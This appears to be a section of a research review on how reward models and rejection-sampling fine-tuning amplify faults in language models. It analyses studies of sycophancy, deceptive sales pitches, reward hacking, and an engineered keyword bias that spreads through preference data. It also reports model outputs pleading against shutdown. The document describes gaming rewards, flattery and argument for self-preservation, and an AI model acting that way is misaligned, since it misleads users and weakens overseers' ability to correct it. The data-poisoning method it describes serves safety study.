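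Some grading instructions reward agreement without mentioning sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, each with a judge that followed a rubric for one of 20 values or for its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. Training for a value produced more inappropriate agreement than training for its opposite in all 20 cases, but the effect was modest, and the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to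 produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

A reward model's bias towards agreeing with users, known as sycophancy, is harder to correct than some of its other biases. Fein and colleagues estimated the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to a bias and removed it. This worked well for the bias against uncertain wording. For sycophancy, they found no setting that reduced agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns more generally that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another.

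### Errors that raters cannot see

Raters can only penalise faults they notice. Wang and colleagues describe a reward model as compressing many qualities into a single number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. Equal scores alone would not make fabrication more common, but fabricated answers can score higher if they also have a feature that raters reward, such as confidence.

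Reward models tend to give confidently worded answers higher scores. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, earlier experiments found that adding a higher stated confidence to an otherwise identical answer raised its score. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer but not the wrong one, the reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two versions of the same wrong answer, all five models significantly favoured the one without the phrase. Selecting answers by such a score would favour a model that states its mistakes confidently over one that expresses doubt.

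Vague answers can also go uncorrected. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise broad statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. Their reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that differed in vagueness, mostly by scoring the vague version higher. The reward models favoured vagueness much more than the people in the experiment did, so human taste alone doesn't explain their scores.

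### GPT-4o and short-term approval

Users usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they know the results of following it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

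*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account that OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, traces the problem to reinforcement learning. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

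In the usual tests before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because the trial users had responded well. The trial had much the same weakness as the training signal, since both relied on what users liked at the time.

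The GPT-4o case supports the claim that a score based on user approval can favour sycophancy, but it is not an example of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. OpenAI says it generally fine-tunes its models on good answers "written by humans or existing models" before reinforcement learning, but it does not say that GPT-4o's sycophantic answers became training data.

### The goblin metaphors

A harmless habit gives better evidence about the reuse of model outputs. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Answers written in this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which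 works out to about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The training method was again reinforcement learning. OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs containing those words. OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions.

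OpenAI reports reusing model outputs in this case. It describes a loop in which reinforcement learning makes the habit more common, some of the resulting outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model shows the habit more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, though GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

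The account does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of reinforcement learning, or state that OpenAI picked the reused outputs for their high scores. It therefore shows that a habit was rewarded and that outputs containing it were reused, but it does not provide a measurement of the effect of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

It is also unclear whether mentions of goblins were rewarded directly or only appeared in answers that scored well for other reasons. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors with creatures, which would be a direct reward. But it compared whole outputs, not matched pairs that differed only in whether they mentioned creatures. If playful answers scored well and also tended to mention goblins, the comparison would have had the same result even if the word itself had earned nothing.

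### When the behaviour comes with better answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to test the indirect route. Alignment tampering is a model's influence on the preference data used to train it. A model can have this influence without intending to, or even knowing that it is in training, because it writes the answers that people compare and the comparisons record which answer won but not why.

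The researchers first had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of answer to prompts from HH-RLHF. One kind was accurate and safe, and used the word "AI" in every sentence after the first. The other never used the word and told the user to do something harmful without any warning. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to give either kind with about equal probability when a prompt contained the trigger phrase "can you". When they tested the model, it used "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the trigger phrase and 11.8% of its answers to prompts without it.

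The model then went through a standard training pipeline. It generated four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair for a reward model. GPT-4.1 did not favor the keyword itself, since it chose the version without it in 79.4% of matched pairs. But an answer with the keyword beat one without it in 41.21% of the training pairs, and the reverse happened in only 0.12%. Human raters who judged 993 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

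The reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the keyword itself, even though the keyword had only an indirect advantage in the training data. On new prompts, the model scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs.

Best-of-N sampling with this reward model raised the keyword's rate from 0.20 with one sample to 0.60 with sixteen. Two common training methods, PPO (a form of reinforcement learning) and DPO (which trains directly on the preference pairs), brought it close to 1. The researchers repeated the best-of-N experiment with a different base model, without the trigger, and with a smaller difference in quality between the two kinds of answer.

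| Version of the experiment | Keyword rate, N = 1 | Keyword rate, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 20% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as the base model | 24.4% | 78.2% |
| No trigger phrase | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Weak link between keyword and quality | 11.0% | 33.2% |

The trigger is not essential. Only about a fifth of the prompts in HH-RLHF contain "can you", so those prompts alone could not have produced a rate of 60%. In the version without a trigger, the keyword came with better answers on every kind of prompt, and its rate rose almost as fast as possible. The measured rate was 65.0%. Even if an answer with the keyword had won whenever at least one of the two samples contained it, the rate would have been at most 70.2%.

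Hahm and colleagues also repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other biases in place of the keyword, and all nine became more common as N grew. Three were propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism, and three were promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike. The last three were goals that could help an AI system achieve almost any other goal: preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning. "Resource acquisition" and "cognitive enhancement" were less alarming than they sound, as the first meant asking the user for more information or data to improve the conversation and the second included asking for feedback. The argument for self-preservation was more serious because it emphasised what users would lose by turning the model off.

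The biased preference data could also affect models without the built-in link. The researchers used PPO to train two ordinary models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with reward models fitted to the biased data. At the checkpoint with the best answers, the keyword's rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. In a separate best-of-N test, the bias grew even when only 5% of the preference pairs favoured the keyword and the rest came from the original dataset.

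### Reward models that dislike the keyword

Using a reward model that has never seen the biased data does not necessarily avoid the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public ones (Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM). In matched pairs, all four scored the version with the keyword "AI" higher in only 13–30% of cases. But when the researchers used them for best-of-N sampling on the engineered model's answers, the keyword still became more common as N grew.

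In matched pairs, Skywork-Reward gave answers with the keyword an average of 3.18 points and answers without it 7.70, a penalty of about 4.5 points. But among the engineered model's own answers, those with the keyword averaged −6.34 and those without it −37.4. This 31-point lead in quality was about seven times the size of the penalty.

Skywork-Reward is an example of both routes. Fein and colleagues found that it favoured answers agreeing with a mistaken user in 31% of cases. A test with matched pairs would detect that preference but would have found no preference for the keyword. To find an indirect advantage, developers have to score their own model's answers and compare the scores of answers that show the behaviour with the scores of those that don't.

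A small advantage in quality is enough to amplify a trait. To link a keyword weakly to quality, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini turn poor answers into versions that contained the keyword and were only slightly better. The keyword's rate still tripled, from 11.0% to 33.2%. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of thirty if it is equally consistent. When the researchers made answers with and without the keyword about equally good, the rate did not rise. Answers with the keyword then lost slightly more comparisons against answers without it than they won. This control is the strongest evidence in the paper that the link with quality caused the amplification.

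### Why removing the bias cost quality

Hahm and colleagues tested three kinds of reward model that other researchers had designed to resist reward hacking. InfoRM is designed to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences, WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, and RRM adds training pairs built from answers to unrelated prompts. Hahm and colleagues measured quality by how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Ties counted as half, so a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement.

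| Reward model used for PPO | Highest keyword rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | above 0.9 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The reward models that limited the keyword most also improved the answers least. In best-of-N sampling they did not limit the keyword, and its rate rose in nearly the same way with all three models.

The training data explain much of this trade-off. To learn that quality matters and the keyword does not, a reward model needs examples in which a good answer without the keyword beats a bad answer with it. Only about six of the 5,120 pairs had an answer without the keyword beating one with it. In 41% of the pairs, an answer with the keyword beat one without it, and quality and the keyword explain those results equally well. A method that learns less from those pairs will weaken the preference for the keyword, but it will also lose much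 of the information about quality that those pairs contain. The engineered model makes this harder because most of its good answers contain the keyword, so a reward that discourages the word also discourages those answers.

Repeated relabelling had a similar drawback. In each round the researchers had GPT-4.1 rank new answers from the best model so far, then trained a new reward model on both the new and old comparisons. They then restarted reinforcement learning from the initial model. The first three rounds did little to slow the keyword's rise, the fourth slowed it and the fifth largely suppressed it, but by then the win rate was also improving more slowly.

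Relabelling worked by diluting the comparisons that favoured the keyword. The best model from the first round used the keyword in almost every answer, so most new comparisons were between two answers that both contained it. Such pairs don't train a reward model to favour the keyword. Over five rounds, they grew from 3% to 65% of the dataset, while pairs in which only the winner had the keyword shrank from 41% to 17%. Pairs in which only the loser had it, which would have trained the reward model to give answers with the keyword lower scores, never exceeded 0.12%.

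### Whether ordinary models have such a link

The main objection to the experiment is that the researchers created the correlation themselves. They instructed one model to write excellent answers with the keyword and dangerous ones without it, then trained another model on both. Few ordinary models would show such a sharp contrast. The version with a weak link partly answers the objection by showing that the contrast doesn't have to be large, but the researchers still decided which answers would be better. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that whether the phenomenon emerges naturally in standard training "remains an open question".

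Their controls showed no sign of it for this keyword. When they used SARM to choose among answers from the two ordinary models, the keyword's frequency fell from 15.6% to 13.4% in one and from 17.6% to 14.8% in the other as N rose from 4 to 16. They also built a detector for cases where a model's answers to the same prompt form two clusters, one scoring higher than the other. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the engineered model and only 2 of 200 for a model fine-tuned normally on HH-RLHF. But the detector is unreliable, since fewer than half of the prompts it flagged contained the trigger. There is also no particular reason for an arbitrary word like "AI" to accompany good answers.

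Other behaviours may be more closely tied to quality. The paper cites earlier work in which reward models trained to favour truthful statements also showed political bias, and work in which models trained by reinforcement learning showed stronger tendencies towards goals such as self-preservation. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that training a model to exploit a reward model's bias towards either sycophancy or length also increased the other. These findings make natural links plausible, but none measures whether a model's harmful answers to a given prompt are better than its harmless ones. Africa and Mani's curves of harm against score come closer to measuring this, and most were nearly flat. Even where no natural link exists, an adversary able to alter the training data could create a link on purpose, as Hahm and colleagues did.

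## What happened to models trained on selected answers

Two studies fine-tuned models on selected answers and then measured the harm. In one, a simulated audience chose between texts written by ordinary models. In the other, the researchers first gave models a known fault, and they also trained on unselected answers as a control. Harm rose in some experiments and fell in others, and selection explains only part of the changes.

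### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write text that an audience would choose. The paper came out in October 2025 and appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

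Each task had 1,024 training items. The model wrote two texts for each item, and 20 simulated audience members each picked the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played every audience member, using a short biography for each. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winning texts, without a safety check to remove misleading ones. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with two candidates and the audience's vote as the proxy reward.

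To measure harm, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each text:

- For sales pitches, it judged whether the text would probably count as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, a standard taken from US consumer law.
- For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant a number or other quantitative claim that the source did not contain.
- Speeches counted as populist if they used charged language such as "take back".
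- Posts counted as unsafe if they encouraged or glamorised dangerous or illegal acts.

The paper's abstract, including the ICML version, often pairs a gain in popularity with an increase in harm from a different model or training method. The rates below are for rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
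| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in speeches | 26.69% | 30.01% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 0.98% | 1.24% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was the rate of disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.78% to 6.64%. The same procedure more than doubled that rate in Qwen's posts.

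Some of the changes were mild. In one example, a pitch for a watch case mentioned "high-quality materials" only after fine-tuning, and the product description did not support the claim. In another, the speech written before fine-tuning praised a candidate for defending the Constitution, while the one written after it accused the "radical progressive left" of attacking the Constitution.

### How much of the rise came from selection

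Several of the rates are so low that they depend on only a few dozen texts. The published figures are consistent with three runs of 1,024 texts each, or 3,072 in total. If so, misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose from 28 texts to 44, and unsafe encouragement in Llama's posts rose from 30 to 38. If the texts were independent, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one in Qwen's pitches about 6% of the time. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from 51 texts to 122, is much too large to be due to chance.

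But selection alone doesn't easily explain such a large increase. Choosing the better of two answers can at most double the rate of a behaviour in the training set, and Qwen's rate rose by a factor of 2.4. Sampling error could explain the difference, but even an exact doubling would require posts with invented figures to beat nearly every post without them. Fine-tuning probably changed the model in other ways too, for example by teaching it a punchier style that uses figures more often.

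The sales results also fit poorly with the idea that the models misled people because misleading text wins. After fine-tuning, Qwen's pitches beat the original model's only 0.08 percentage points more often than an even split, yet its misrepresentation rate rose by more than half. Llama's pitches beat an even split by 6.26 points, while its misrepresentation rate barely changed. El and Zou acknowledge that the link between success and harm is less clear for Qwen's sales pitches.

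El and Zou did not train a control model on a random choice from each pair, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the audience's choices from that of fine-tuning itself.

### A different simulated audience

The results were more mixed when El and Zou repeated the experiment with another audience. They replaced the biographies with each person's age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning still increased misrepresentation and populism in both models. However, it reduced unsafe encouragement in both, and it reduced disinformation in posts from 2.70% to 2.38% in Qwen and from 5.86% to 4.39% in Llama. Overall, five of the ten rates fell. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on the behaviour and on how they describe the audience.

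Before training, 7.78% of Llama's posts contained disinformation in the original experiment, but only 5.86% did in this version. The published instructions for writing posts don't mention the audience, so the untrained model should have had about the same rate both times. The 1.9-point gap is larger than the 1.1-point fall that followed training in the original experiment. Qwen's starting rates also differed, at 1.66% and 2.70%. If the higher rate is more accurate, Qwen's increase to 3.97% was about 1.3 points rather than 2.3.

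### Simulated people and model judges

It isn't obvious whom the simulated audiences represent. One of the sample biographies belongs to Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, for example. So El and Zou tested some sales pitches on real people. In 925 choices covering 49 products, 38 participants preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, which closely matched the gain in simulation.

The test supports the simulation as a measure of persuasion, but it used a Llama model trained by a different method, which learns from the audience's written comments as well as its choices. The test also didn't measure whether participants noticed false claims. The researchers point out that real users may know enough to penalise invented facts, in which case training on their choices might produce less deception than the simulation did.

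The judge's accuracy matters most for rare behaviours. The researchers compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 20 texts for each question. The verdicts matched on 18 of the 20 texts for each of four questions, and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. This agreement is reasonable, but the sample is too small to detect an error that affects one harmless text in a hundred. When the judge flags only about 1% of texts, such errors could account for most of them. The errors would largely cancel out when comparing rates before and after training, unless training also changed the style of the texts in a way that affected the judge.

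### Models with a built-in fault

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, avoided the problem of rare behaviour by using model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a known fault so they can study it. The starting rates below are averages over the paper's main experiments.

| Fault | How the researchers created it | How they tested for it | Starting rate |
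|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 examples of cheating on harmless tasks | 24 tasks, such as coding problems where the model can hard-code the expected results | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice | 56 open questions, mostly on other subjects | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance go with praise | Reviews that break this pattern | 40.3% |
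| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | Similar problems in which the user is wrong | 77.6% |

Emergent misalignment means that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The sycophantic models generalised in a similarly broad way. They were trained only on examples in which the user was right, but then agreed with users who were wrong.

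After creating the fault, the researchers had each model answer new prompts, fine-tuned it on a training set built from its answers, and measured the fault again. They tested seven methods of consistency training, their term for making a model agree with itself. ICML lists the paper as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*.

### Selection by a reward model, and a control

Another experiment used ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored several answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one went into the training set. As a control, Africa and Mani trained the same four models on one answer per prompt, without scoring or selection. Both experiments had 20 runs per fault, five for each model.

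| Fault | Reward model: runs with a fall | Reward model: average change (points) | p-value | Control: runs with a fall | Control: average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 0.263 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 0.041 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 0.503 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 0.0004 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

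Each p-value is for the reward-model runs and gives the chance of a split between rises and falls at least this uneven if both were equally likely. The p-values depend only on the direction of the changes, so the sycophancy result is highly significant even though the average rise was only 1.5 points. With four faults tested, the usual correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and only the sycophancy result meets that threshold.

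Selecting answers with the reward model did not further reduce reward hacking or emergent misalignment. Both fell by about the same amount in the control.

Sycophancy is the only fault for which the average change went in opposite directions with and without the reward model, and the two changes differed by 2.2 points. This fits the argument that selection amplifies behaviour that a score favours. However, the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.0004 would normally justify, because that test compares the result with an even split and not with the control. Sycophancy fell in 2 of 20 runs with the reward model and 6 of 20 without it, and an exact test comparing those counts gives a p-value of about 0.24.

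The paper's way of counting may also exaggerate the effect. It counts how often a fault became less common, so runs with no change are grouped with runs in which the fault became more common. Some models may have agreed with nearly every mistaken user from the start, leaving little room for an increase. If their rates stayed the same, these models would look like evidence of amplification.

It is also unclear which prompts the selection step used. In the original sycophancy data, the user is always right. If the selection prompts came from the same data, agreeing with the user was always correct, so the reward model had no sycophantic answers to select. Any increase in sycophancy would then have come from the model learning to agree more readily in general.

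The control also differed from the other experiments in using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, whereas most of the selection methods sampled their answers with some randomness. Africa and Mani acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this difference from the effect of selection.

### Other ways of building the training set

The paper's main experiments used five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and five methods of building a training set from a model's answers. Only two of the methods, self-confidence and diverse decoding, choose the highest-scoring of several answers.

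| Method | How it builds the training set | Sycophancy (points) | Reward hacking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Takes the answer, out of three, that the model itself finds most probable | +4.2 | −2.8 |
| Diverse decoding | Generates three answers in different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose | −1.7 | −27.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | Keeps an answer if it agrees with the answer in another format | +4.2 | −2.0 |
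| Self-refinement | Has the model revise its own draft | +7.8 | −11.6 |
| Self-rewarding | Has the model grade one answer and adds the grade to the text | +6.0 | −1.5 |

Rewriting a draft and adding a grade produced the largest average increases in sycophancy. Neither method chooses between answers or discards any, so selection of high-scoring answers can't explain those increases. Of the two methods that do choose by score, self-confidence increased sycophancy and diverse decoding slightly reduced it. Sycophancy fell in only 4 of 27 self-confidence runs (p = 0.0003). It fell in 11 of 26 diverse decoding runs, which is consistent with chance.

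Multi-view consistency offers the cleanest comparison with the control. Both methods generate their answers without randomness, but multi-view consistency then discards those that don't agree across formats. On the runs the two had in common, it left sycophancy 7.2 points higher than the control did (p = 0.042). This is the best evidence in the paper that filtering a model's own answers can make it more sycophantic, but it is only one of several comparisons, and the filter also leaves fewer training examples. The corresponding difference for self-confidence was 6.7 points (p = 0.062).

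Diverse decoding provides the best evidence that selection can suppress a fault. It reduced reward hacking in 20 of 27 runs, and by 28.9 points more than the control on the runs they shared (p < 0.001). In Llama-3.1-8B, the average fall was 61.3 points. The ranking model may have ranked honest attempts above hacked ones. The fall may instead have come from the unusual mix of three candidates, one each from greedy decoding, random sampling and a search for probable whole answers. Training on a random choice from the same three candidates would have separated these explanations.

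### The measured η curves

If selection explains these changes, the rate of a fault should vary with the score. To measure this rate, η(s), Africa and Mani sorted answers by score into ten groups and calculated the fault's rate in each. They did this for reward hacking and sycophancy, with three scoring methods and with a smaller and a larger Llama model. In most cases, the rate varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. For example, the rate of reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama ranged from 47% to 56% when the scores came from diverse decoding.

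The nearly flat curves are good evidence that selection didn't cause the large effects, such as the fall of 27.7 points, but it could have caused the small ones. Suppose the rate rises steadily from 47% for the lowest scores to 56% for the highest. The best of three answers lies on average at the 75th percentile of the scores, compared with the 50th for a random answer, so selection would raise the rate by about a quarter of nine points, or 2.3 points. That is more than the 1.5-point rise in sycophancy after selection by the reward model. The curves also don't include scores from the outside reward model, so they can't show whether it gave sycophantic answers higher scores.

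The paper singles out one curve as sloped, the one for reward hacking in the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, but describes it inconsistently. It says that the top-scoring answers had the lowest rate of hacking, then treats the curve as a sign that selection would amplify hacking. By the paper's proposition, selection suppresses a behavior whose rate falls as the score rises. Suppression would match the average fall of 14.9 points in this model's reward hacking.

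### Changing the number of candidates

Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 in tests of reward hacking with Llama-3.1-8B. If η rises or falls steadily with the score, the effect of selection should grow with the number of candidates, but it did not. With one candidate, meaning no selection, reward hacking fell by 14.6% to 22.0% depending on the method, which was the best or nearly the best result for every method. Under diverse decoding, reward hacking rose by 9.8% with two candidates and 4.9% with four.

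The researchers take this as evidence that selection is not the main cause of the changes, but the experiment may be too small to show that. The percentages seem to be changes relative to a starting rate of 22.78%, or 41 hacked answers out of 180, since nearly all of them are multiples of 1/41. If so, the largest fall was nine hacked answers and the largest rise was four. Two independent samples of 180 answers at the starting rate would typically differ by about eight hacked answers, so most of the changes could be noise.

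### Shifts in the training distribution

Africa and Mani propose that fine-tuning changed the faults mainly because the answers in the training set differed overall from those the model normally gave. They define the size of this shift as

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

*P* is the distribution of the model's own answers to prompt *x*, and *Q* is the distribution of the answers in the training set. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *Q* differs from *P* and is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

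If a developer samples one answer per prompt as the model normally would, *Q* equals *P*, and training on those answers does not, on average, tend to change the model's behaviour on the same prompts. Greedy decoding makes *Q* differ from *P*. Suppose a model hacks a task 60% of the time, using six different tricks with a probability of 10% each, and gives the same honest answer the other 40% of the time. The honest answer is the most probable one, so if greedy decoding finds it, the training set will contain no hacking.

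This example fits the paper's observation that the models hacked tasks in many different ways, while their sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of agreement and praise. Africa and Mani suggest that training on a model's own answers suppresses varied, fragile faults and reinforces consistent ones. If so, greedy decoding should have made sycophancy more common, because the models already agreed with mistaken users most of the time, but the average rate of sycophancy fell slightly in the control.

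The formula for the shift doesn't separate the effect of decoding from that of selection either, because choosing the highest-scoring answer also makes *Q* differ from *P*.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced up to half of the training answers with answers from a Llama model of the same size that had not learned to hack. The reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When the replacements came from a much larger Llama model, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The source of the answers clearly mattered, and a more capable source did not help. The two starting figures, 19.5% and 24.9%, should be the same because neither training set contained replacements yet, so the difference between them gives an idea of the noise. Africa and Mani say that a complete causal explanation is still missing.

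### Instruction-tuned and larger models

Most users talk to instruction-tuned models, which developers have already trained to follow requests and often to respond to human preferences. Consistency training had almost no effect on sycophancy in this kind of model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both.

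The base model accounts for nearly all of the average increase in sycophancy that the paper attributes to consistency training. That average was 4.1 points across five methods and five models. The base model's rise of 19.8 points contributes almost 4 of those points, which leaves an average rise of about 0.3 points for the three models outside this pair.

Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning strongly protects models against this effect. That may be true, but they compared only one pair of small models. They had also trained both models to be sycophantic beforehand, and if the instruction-tuned one already agreed with nearly every mistaken user, it could hardly have agreed more often. They recommend testing for harm after consistency training in either case.

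The pattern was different in larger models. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2 points. Sycophancy rose by an average of 8.2 points but fell in four runs. The researchers suggest that larger models reward hack more coherently, which would make the behavior more stable. They call these results exploratory because they used only one random seed per model, so all runs for a given model and fault started from the same faulty version.

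### Verdicts on the faults

Model judges also produced many of Africa and Mani's figures. For emergent misalignment, GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers also tested cutoffs from 20 to 40 on 75 trained models. The misalignment rate fell in at least 96% of the models at every cutoff. The average fall was 1.6 points at a cutoff of 20 and 6.7 points at 40, so training mainly removed borderline answers and had less effect on the worst ones.

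In the sycophancy test, GPT-4o had to label each reply as either agreeing with the user's wrong answer or correcting it, even if the reply was confused or evasive. Fine-tuning that made replies clearer could therefore change the measured rate of sycophancy without changing how often the model accepted a wrong answer.

The models also complied more with forbidden requests after consistency training, although none of the four faults involved this. The average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures harmful compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. Selection is unlikely to be the main cause, because self-refinement (0.139) and self-rewarding (0.136), which don't choose between answers, had higher averages than self-confidence (0.113) and diverse decoding (0.065), which do.

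## Repeated rounds and the spread to other behaviour

When a developer repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model trained in one round writes the candidate answers for the next. A behaviour that was almost absent at first can become common enough to be selected often. For example, if a behaviour always gets the top score and appears in 0.1% of answers, choosing the best of 32 answers raises its rate to 3.2% among those selected. If the model imitates the selected answers perfectly, a second round raises the rate to 64% and a third to almost 100%.

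If every answer has a fixed score, each round raises P(S ≤ t), the probability that an answer scores at most *t*, to the power N. Two rounds of best-of-32 therefore have the same effect as choosing the best of 1,024 answers once, and three rounds have the same effect as choosing the best of 32,768. Real training falls short of this because the model imitates the chosen answers imperfectly.

Repetition can also reverse the effect. Suppose again that a model's harmless answers all score 1, while 90% of its harmful answers score 0 and 10% score 2. Selecting the best of 4 answers lowers the rate of harm from 5% to 2.0% in the first round, but the rate then climbs to 7.7%, 27% and 72% over the next three. A developer who measured harm only after the first round would conclude that selection had made the model safer.

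The answers become less varied at the same time. Selection removes the kinds that score badly, and chance removes some of the others. If each of the 2,048 answers in a training set has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being a particular kind, there is a 37% chance that the set contains none of that kind. A model that copied such a set exactly would never produce that kind of answer again.

### What repeated selection converges to

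Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this process leads. In their model, people see K outputs and pick one, with probability proportional to e^r, where *r* is the output's reward. This extends the usual pairwise formula to more than two options. The next model trains only on the picks. One round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that is always below K, which matches the N-fold limit for best-of-N sampling. When K is large, the factor is proportional to e^r, so after *t* rounds

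$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)}$$

where *p₀* is the starting model. If harmful answers all score one point more than harmless ones, each round multiplies the odds of harm by 2.7. A rate of 5% becomes 12.5% after one round, 51% after three and 95% after six. With only two options per choice, the first round would raise it to just 7.2%.

The formula also describes the result of reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight 1/*t* for moving away from the starting model. Each extra round of selection therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, so in this idealised setting, findings about reinforcement learning also apply to repeated imitation.

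As the rounds continue, the average reward rises towards the highest the starting model could reach, and the differences in reward between outputs disappear. The gain in each round is at least proportional to the remaining variance of e^r, so progress can slow as the outputs become more alike in reward. In the limit, the model gives only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same proportions as the starting model gave them. The final rate of harm is therefore η at the top score. If none of the top-scoring answers are harmful, harm eventually disappears, even if it rises for several rounds first.

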